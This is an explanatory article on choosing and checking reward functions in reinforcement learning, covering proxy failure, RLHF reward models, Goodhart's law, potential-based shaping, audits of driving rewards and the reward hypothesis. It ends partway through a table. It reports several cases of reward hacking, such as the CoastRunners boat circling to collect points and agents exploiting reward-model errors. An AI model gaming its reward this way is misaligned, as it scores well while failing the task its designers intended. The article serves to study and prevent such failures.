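# Choosing objectives for learning systems when narrow proxies may mislead

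## What is a learning system's objective, and why is it usually a proxy?

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. During training, a formula scores the result of the program's outputs or actions, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that the score tends to improve. The system's objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. Designers usually want something broader, such as a tidy kitchen or a helpful answer, but a computer can rarely measure that goal directly. They therefore choose something measurable to stand in for it, called a proxy. Many proxies work well, but some mislead, as in the standard example of a boat in a video game.

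In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing well enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained boat instead steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score averaged 20 per cent above that of human players.

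The training succeeded in raising the score, but the score was a poor proxy for racing on that particular course. Proxy failure occurs when pursuing a proxy worsens results on the intended goal. When a trained system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

### Objective, reward and policy

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats several terms for the objective as roughly equivalent. A loss is an objective that training lowers, such as the share of photographs a program mislabels, and a reward is one that training raises. The boat learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on rewards. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to what the system does or brings about. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation.

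In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2025) explains these terms with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater more or less at random. Over many rounds, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the choices that came before higher reward, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm.

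An action now affects what happens later, so the algorithm has to look at the total over time. The usual objective is the expected cumulative reward of a policy π:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

Here *R*₁ is the reward at the first step, *R*₂ the reward at the second, and so on up to the last step, *T*. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all the outcomes that could occur by chance while the system follows the policy. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the room needs two steps to warm up and then stays in range for three. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and with γ at 0.9 the discounted total is about 2.2.

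The formula has no term for comfort or racing. The boat's total grew each time the three targets reappeared, and it ended up higher than the boat could have reached by completing the course normally.

How far training exploits such a gap depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process searches for options that score well on the objective. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a simple model in which someone can observe only a proxy for their goal and accepts only options whose proxy score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer and more unusual options. For example, an employer who hires only the top scorer out of ten thousand applicants on a written test puts far more pressure on the test than one who rejects only the bottom tenth. Longer training or a more capable learner has much the same effect as a higher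 threshold, though whether the added pressure does harm depends on how the proxy differs from the goal.

### Rewards learned from human judgement

Helpful conversation has no built-in score like the one in CoastRunners, so designers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this method up to modern systems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each clip a number, and the difference between the numbers determines the predicted chance that the person will prefer a given clip. The chance is 50 per cent if the numbers are equal, about 73 per cent for a clip that leads by 1, and about 88 per cent for one that leads by 2. Elo ratings in chess likewise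 turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the person's choices. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the reward model's numbers, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to reward with a hand-written formula.

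Language models are trained in a similar way. People compare two answers to the same prompt, the reward model learns from these comparisons to score whole answers, and the language model trains to write answers that score highly. As Lambert explains, each answer counts as one action, so the sum above reduces to a single reward. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how much training can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

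A reward model has errors that an agent can exploit, because it predicts human ratings, which are themselves only a proxy for the intended goal. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong, a table-tennis video game, when they gathered all their human comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of what counts as good play. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns, because its changing policy keeps producing behaviour that the early comparisons did not cover.

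### The goal, the objective and what the system pursues

When people discuss what an AI system is "trying to do", they may mean the intended goal, the objective used in training, or whatever the trained system ends up pursuing. Rudner and Toner illustrate a similar distinction with a robot that carries a mug. The designer wants the robot to put the mug in its new place within a certain time without breaking anything (the "ideal specification"). The training uses a formula, which might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalize it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot (the "design specification"). The "revealed specification" is what the robot does in use.

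Behaviour, however, does not settle what a system pursues. Nine years after writing the post about the boat with Dario Amodei, Jack Clark said in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that the boat would keep setting itself on fire as long as it obtained "its goal, which was the high score". That is one reading, but a policy that had only learned to circle in this lagoon at this speed, because doing so had been rewarded in training, would have produced the same video. To tell whether the boat was pursuing a goal or repeating a routine, one would have to move the targets and see whether it went after them.

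The ambiguity remains even when the objective is a good one. If every target lay on the direct route to the finish, a boat that hit them all and won might have learned to steer for targets, to steer for the finish line, or to follow a memorised path. These policies would earn the same reward on that course but would behave differently on the next one. So a good objective does not guarantee that the trained system pursues it, and a system trained on a flawed objective need not adopt the flaw as an aim. Clark also said there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that merely correlates with being helpful. This seems right about the gap between goal and objective, but it leaves open what either system pursues.

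A similar distinction exists in biology. Natural selection favors fitness, the success of an organism or gene in leaving copies in later generations, but the animals it has shaped pursue food, warmth and mates. Researchers disagree about what this implies for trained systems.

### Why designers use proxies, and when a proxy is good enough

Often nobody can write the intended goal down. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would measure whether the table is clean. People can recognise a clean table, but their attention costs money, and reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score directly. Training a reward model on human comparisons of the agent's behaviour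 reduced the feedback needed to less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. In the video game experiments, 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

Rudner and Toner note that systems also struggle to learn even a simple objective if reaching it takes a long time or many decisions in a row. A boat that begins by steering at random will seldom cross a finish line, so a reward given only there would provide almost no feedback. Targets along the route provide it every few seconds. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so an agent trained on the game's own score learned little. Human raters tended to give credit for any progress towards overtaking, and an agent trained on their judgements did better than the one trained on the score.

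OpenAI observed in its post about the boat that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well. Image recognition is the clearest case. The goal is a program that classifies any image correctly, while the objective is to make as few errors as possible on a fixed collection of images that people have labelled. This proxy works because a correct label is very nearly what the designer wants, the designer can count errors on labelled images kept out of training, and the program cannot alter the labels or choose which pictures it meets. The boat differed on all three points. Its score was only loosely connected with racing, the benchmark relied on that same score, and the boat steered itself into a lagoon that the designers had not thought about. Even for images, the proxy weakens if the labels are wrong or if the pictures the program meets in use look unlike the collection.

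Predicting the next word of a text is a rougher proxy for answering sensibly, but a very productive one. Lambert illustrates what it leaves out with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained only to predict the next word. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but then continued, as text on the web does, with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Developers keep next-word prediction for what it teaches the model, then train the model further on other objectives to turn it into an assistant.

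### What Goodhart and Campbell said

Governments ran into trouble with proxies well before machine learning did. In *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart (2018) describes how central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s as a way to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart made the remark now known as Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

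Goodhart meant this as a humorous aside and says that it rested on limited observation, not deeper analysis. Radix's *Big data* reports that he later told an interviewer he is better known for this "throwaway line" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. The evidence was thin, and some of the pattern might have appeared even if nobody had reacted to the targets, because a relationship chosen for having the best record among several probably owes part of that record to luck and tends to do worse afterwards. Goodhart himself attributes the pattern to incentives, since people adjust their behaviour to meet a target and authorities like to show that they have hit the targets they set.

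Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes. Manheim and Garrabrant think it arguably came before Goodhart's. It holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social process it was meant to monitor. The point about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's sentence, which described only a statistical relationship that stops holding.

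Most people know Goodhart's law only through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This drops Goodhart's "tend to" and extends a remark about monetary statistics to every measure. Readers may also assume from it that the goal itself must suffer, which does not follow. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may then correlate less than before, but the pupils need not be worse off. Similarly, training makes an image classifier better at recognising images, even though its error rate on the training images becomes misleadingly low, which is why designers count errors on images they held back.

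## How do designers write and check a reward function?

In CoastRunners the reward came with the game. Most tasks have no built-in score, so somebody has to write the reward as a formula. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture for practitioners, Knox advises specifying how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Knox's example is an agent on a grid that should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 for every step until it arrives works because the total is then minus the travel time, so the quickest route has the highest total. A reward of +1 for every step towards the goal looks similar, but an agent can collect more of it by stepping back and forth and never arriving.

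### From an outcome to a formula

For some tasks, the reward can depend on the outcome alone. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the reward that DeepMind used to master the board game Go: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before that. The researchers still had to choose among rule sets, which differ on a few rare final positions, and they needed one that yields a computable score.

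More often, designers add partial credit along the way, like the points for targets in CoastRunners. For the team video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers rewarded a weighted mix of signals from the game. Dota experts chose the weights and changed them only a handful of times. An agent rewarded only for winning trained about ten times more slowly. Sony's researchers, training an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo, rewarded progress around the track and penalised leaving it, hitting walls and losing traction. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent, because this earned plenty of reward for progress without the risk of a collision. The researchers then added a reward for passing.

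When a reward has several terms, the designer has to weigh them against each other. One published reward for crossing a road junction, which Knox quotes, gives −0.01 for each time step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Ignoring the time penalty, ten successful crossings offset one collision, a rate that probably nobody chose on purpose.

The designer also sets the discount, γ. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value, while at 0.8 a reward 20 steps away counts for about 1 per cent. In principle the discount is part of the task, like the weights, but practitioners often pick a value that works with their algorithm. Then they train an agent, watch what it does, change the formula and train again.

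### What trial and error does to a reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of 24 expert practitioners surveyed had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm does well with it may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested for this in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

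The researchers tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They trained ten agents on each reward, ranked the rewards by the number of hunger-free steps during training, and then repeated this with a different discount or a different learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates). They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, and got values between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it averaged about 94,000 hunger-free steps out of a possible 400,000 with a discount of 0.8, but about 13,000 with a discount of 0.99.

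Part of this result has little to do with learning, since a new discount can change which behaviour earns the highest total. Comparing algorithms is a cleaner test. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards hand-written by practitioners. Tau was 0.25 for one pair of algorithms and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five, though with so few rewards most of these figures are hard to tell from zero or from a weak relationship. Only one pair of algorithms did best with the same reward, which counted hunger-free steps and gave no partial credit. The low correlations also cast doubt on published comparisons between algorithms, because a reward tuned on one algorithm favours that algorithm.

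The 107 rewards came from a second study, in which 30 people who had done research or taken advanced courses in reinforcement learning each spent an hour on the same task. They each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. They tried about four rewards each on average. All but one added partial credit, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain count.

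Booth and colleagues tested whether each final reward captured the task by calculating the best policy for it and checking whether that policy minimised hunger. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. The researchers take this as support for methods that treat a written reward as evidence of the designer's goal rather than a definition of it.

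They also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted their reward. A participant counted as overfitting if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, any of their earlier rewards did clearly better than the one they submitted. This criterion was fairly easy to meet, but some of the gaps were large. One participant gave up a reward that produced about 138,000 hunger-free steps with one of the algorithms and submitted another that produced about 1,000.

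The transcripts suggest why so many rewards were wrong. Most participants (83 per cent) scored each situation by how good it was in itself, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. These numbers rank the situations sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink for ever. An agent that stays there collects 0.3 a step, while a trip to the food risks thirst on the way at −1 a step. These results come from one small grid world where the true measure of success was known, and in a real task the designer may have nothing to reveal the mistake.

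### Bonuses that cannot create a loop

Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards to guide learning. In a well-known failure from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the university slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

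A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. The agent receives credit on entering a promising state and pays it back on leaving. Over a path from *s*₀ to *s*_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

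$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \dots = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In the discounted sum of the bonuses, the potential of each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so it cancels. If every state that ends the task has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, whatever route the agent took. The bonus therefore shifts the expected total of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

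An example with three states shows the difference. An agent starts at A and can move only to B. From B it can return to A or go on to the goal G, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If the designer adds an ordinary bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, going straight to G earns 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. Moving back and forth between A and B forever earns 3 on every second step, for a discounted total of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the agent earns more by never reaching G.

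Now let the potentials be 0 at A, 3 at B and 0 at G. The step from A to B gives a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and leaving B in either direction gives a bonus of −3. The discounted total bonus for a round trip from A to B and back is 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.

| Discounted total from A | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

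The bonus can still speed up learning, because the agent gets 2.7 the first time it reaches B, perhaps long before it first reaches the goal. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless the designer knows more about how the environment works.

The guarantee depends on how the task ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that researchers often cut training into episodes of fixed length, which may stop the agent in a state whose potential is not zero. An agent that runs out of time at B keeps extra reward that it would otherwise have lost, and that can change which policy is best. The leftover reward is small when episodes are long. For example, with a discount of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, it is about 4 per cent of the final state's potential.

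More importantly, the theorem concerns the best policy, not the one that training finds. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with a limited view to cross a small grid through a single gap in a wall or in a strip of lava. None of the 20 runs with an ordinary progress bonus learned the task. On the lava grid, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest open route than with no bonus. A potential based on straight-line distance brought no clear gain and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

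The deaths follow from the rule about final states. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but lava also ends the task, so its potential had to be 0 as well. Halfway across, stepping into lava gave an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the bonuses add up to the same amount either way and lava is never the best choice, but an agent that still acts almost at random has not learned that yet. A designer who shapes a reward for a real machine would want to know about accidents during training as well as the final policy.

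### Checks on published driving rewards

Shaping is tempting in driving because the outcome of a trip comes only at its end. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. In 13 of the 19, designers had used shaping, such as rewarding cars for keeping to the centre of the lane or away from other vehicles, or penalising them for changing lanes. Such rules of thumb can misfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten rewards examined closely included shaping, and none of their designers had separated it from the true reward or shown that it left the best policy unchanged. The paper recommends defining the shaping and true rewards separately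 and reporting an agent's total on each.

Their next check compares the totals a reward gives to two outcomes that everybody would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher total. Knox's lecture shows how easily this happens with an example in which a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for a crash, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. These rewards may still give the highest total to a safe arrival, so a car able to drive perfectly could learn to arrive safely. The fault shows when the car cannot drive safely and should stay parked.

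The third check finds the crash risk that a reward implicitly accepts. It asks what share *p* of trips must end safely for driving to earn the same expected total as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here *G* is the total reward of a drive. With Knox's illustrative totals of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, *p* is 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one collision every 55 kilometres. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that earns more reward on average by driving than by staying parked.

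For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans of various ages drive between collisions reported to the police. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would still have earned as much reward by driving as by not driving. The comparison is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves room for a good deal of error. The teenager's crash rate is the rate for all drivers of that age, multiplied by 37 to allow for alcohol, and one of the nine rewards was meant for a racing game. Knox and colleagues also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the projects discounted them in training, so the totals describe the task as written and not exactly what the algorithms maximised.

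Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties mild, because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers also cannot look up the right penalty in a safety standard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) found no standard that defines safe driving in a form usable in a reward.

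The other five checks are less exact. Designers should look for loopholes by comparing the total reward for a drive that includes an unwanted behaviour with the total for the same drive without it. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them; all eight research groups that described their design process had used it. Designers should also look for outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as passengers' comfort, and for outcomes that it counts twice, as when it penalises both collisions and repair bills. The last two warning signs are designing the reward by trial and error and describing the task incompletely. Only one of the ten papers gave its reward, discount, time step and stopping rules in full.

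Even a reward without these faults can be hard to get right. Knox and colleagues tried to write a single term for progress, starting with the share of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway scores the same on this measure as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but the researchers would much prefer to commute in the second car.

### Measuring agreement with human rankings

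The parked-car test works only if somebody thinks of the right pair of drives. A more general approach is to collect many human comparisons and count how often the reward's totals agree with them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If the reward and the person agree on *P* pairs and disagree on *Q*, and there are no ties, it is

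$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and ties change only the denominator. The designer can calculate it without knowing a "true" reward. Potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged as long as the compared drives start from the same conditions, which is desirable because such shaping does not change the task.

Their worked example uses the same totals of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, and adds a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The gamble's expected total is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs. The reward function and the person agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

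The coefficient depends on which behaviours people are asked to compare, and it counts a dangerous disagreement the same as a trivial one. Without the gamble, the example has three options and therefore three pairs. The reward ranks all three pairs as the person does, so the coefficient is a perfect 1, even though the same reward still tolerates one crash in six trips. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of behaviours for this reason. They also caution that the score can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really want.

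Within those limits, the coefficient seems to help designers choose a reward. When eleven practitioners compared pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time from the rewards alone and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task's own measure of success, so it was less noisy than a real expert's would be.

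*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder task, which used rankings from a person. Another eleven practitioners chose all eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20 per cent if not. The size of this gap is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five. The work was still laborious, taking 44 adjustments on average with the coefficient and 50 without.

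The researchers therefore trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient directly. This saves the designer time, but testing the models then requires new comparisons, just as testing an image classifier requires images held back from training.

A high coefficient is useful only if it predicts how an agent will behave after training. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for the racing game and used the coefficient to discard unpromising ones before the compute-intensive training. They later checked how well the coefficient predicted which of two trained agents would win a comparison. It was clearly better than guessing only with about 100 comparisons or more. Their own runs had never collected more than 40, so they concluded that the filter had probably helped little. The comparisons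 came from a second AI model, which agreed with human judges on 74 per cent of pairs. The human judges agreed with one another on only 79 per cent, so no reward could have matched them all.

Other common measures do no better. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) used simulations, where the user's true weights are known, to examine two ways of judging a reward that a robot has learned from a user. One measures how close the learned weights are to the true ones, and the other how good the resulting behaviour is in a test setting. In one example, a user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are as close to the truth as weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but on one route the first pair produced a nearly ideal path and the second a clearly worse one. With a different destination, the second pair produced the ideal path and the first fell short.

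They then tried random weights on three simulated robot tasks. Closeness to the true weights correlated only moderately with the quality of the behaviour, at 0.41 to 0.45 on average. The correlation between behaviour in one setting and behaviour in another was 0.44 for a robot moving around people, 0.48 for a simulated car and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks.

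## Can one number express everything a designer wants?

A designer who compares a reward with human rankings hopes that some reward would agree with all of them. Reinforcement learning rests on a broader form of that hope, called the reward hypothesis. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that any goal or purpose can be treated as maximising expected cumulative reward, where each reward is a single number. The hypothesis concerns only whether a suitable reward exists, so it could be true for the goal of keeping a kitchen tidy even if nobody could write that reward down.

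### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the conditions a designer's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The designer compares histories (complete records of what the agent observed and did) and, because chance affects what happens, gambles between histories. The first four conditions below come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of rational choice, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

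| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides, at the same odds, leaves the ranking unchanged | Keeping average risk within a budget |
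| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any added chance of a crash, whatever the gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event may shrink the difference between two continuations, but may not reverse it or create one | Wanting a walk to the office only after a visit to the coffee machine |

A designer who meets the first four conditions can attach a number, called a utility, to every history and rank gambles by their average utility. The reward for each event is then the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total, so the hypothesis holds almost automatically, but each reward may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth condition allows a reward *r* that depends on the latest event alone:

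$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The utility of a history that begins with event *t* and continues with *h* is the reward for *t* plus the discounted utility of *h*. The discount γ may differ from one event to another. The theorem's converse also holds, so if a designer's preferences break any of the five conditions, no reward and discount of this kind can reproduce them.

Few designers would give up transitivity. Completeness is more doubtful, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must rule out incomparable aims. Still, a deployed system must act when two aims conflict. Its reward determines how they are weighed whether or not the designer has a view, much as the road-junction reward made ten crossings offset one collision.

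Continuity gives every driving reward a break-even crash rate, like the five safe trips per crash in Knox's example. A designer might object that no saving of time justifies any extra chance of a fatal crash. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the alternative, which goes back to a 1954 theorem. Each outcome gets a list of numbers, and the designer compares the lists as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry that differs. No single number reproduces such an ordering. But every trip adds some chance of a crash, so a car that put safety strictly first would never drive. Most designers who call safety an absolute priority probably want a very large penalty on risk, or a limit on it.

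### A task that needs memory

The fifth condition fails in ordinary tasks. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent on a grid must visit a coffee machine and then an office, and its position alone does not determine whether it has earned the reward.

A corridor of three squares can show the difficulty. The coffee machine is on the left, the agent starts in the hall in the middle, and the office is on the right. Entering the office ends the task. The designer wants the agent to fetch coffee once and then deliver it. Suppose the reward depends only on the agent's square and its move, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The agent gets 10 for entering the office and a discounted total of *b* for a round trip from the hall to the machine and back.

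| Discounted total from the hall | *b* = 1 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 10 | 10 |
| One trip for coffee | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Two trips for coffee | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Back and forth for ever | 5.3 | 15.8 |

After a round trip, the agent is back in the hall with the same choices and rewards ahead of it. The first trip is worth making only if *b* is more than 1.9, and in that case every later trip is worth making too. At exactly 1.9, all the options tie. Changing the office reward or the discount moves this threshold, but it can't make the first trip worthwhile without making the later ones worthwhile, because the threshold is the same for every trip.

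Now suppose the state also records whether the agent has coffee, and the reward is 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 for everything else. One trip for coffee earns the most, 0.81, as the designer wanted. Two trips earn 0.66, and going straight to the office or going back and forth forever earns 0.

For longer tasks, a reward machine does this bookkeeping by tracking which stage the agent has reached. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this adds enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one, so standard algorithms work again. The added memory also makes the learning problem larger, because each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

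*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways a designer can describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, it proves that some tasks, in some environments, have no matching reward based only on the current state and action. One example works like two rooms that an agent visits in turn, each with a red and a green button. The designer accepts any policy that presses red in one room and green in the other. For "red, then green" to earn more than "red, then red", green must have the higher reward in the second room. But for "green, then red" to earn more than "green, then green", red must have the higher reward there. No reward can satisfy both conditions unless the state records which button the agent pressed first.

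Abel and colleagues tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching reward function. They drew 200 random sets for each setting, using tiny environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so the experiment is little guide to how often practitioners will meet the problem.

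Another of their counterexamples, which requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, is less troubling. Bowling and colleagues answer that the two policies produce identical histories, so the designer has no basis for preferring either. That seems right as long as the state is out of reach. A designer who suspects the agent could reach it should correct the description of the environment.

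### Weighted sums and minimum standards

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich environment could develop all the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might come to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They also argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of aims and different attitudes to risk.

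In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single number restricts what an agent can aim for. They also compare the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The two papers partly address different questions. Even if almost any reward would produce intelligence, as Silver and colleagues suggest, a designer still needs one that produces the right behaviour.

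They disagree most sharply about weighted sums. Suppose an autonomous taxi can drive in one of three styles, each scored out of 10 for punctuality and comfort.

| Style | Punctuality | Comfort | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Gentle | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

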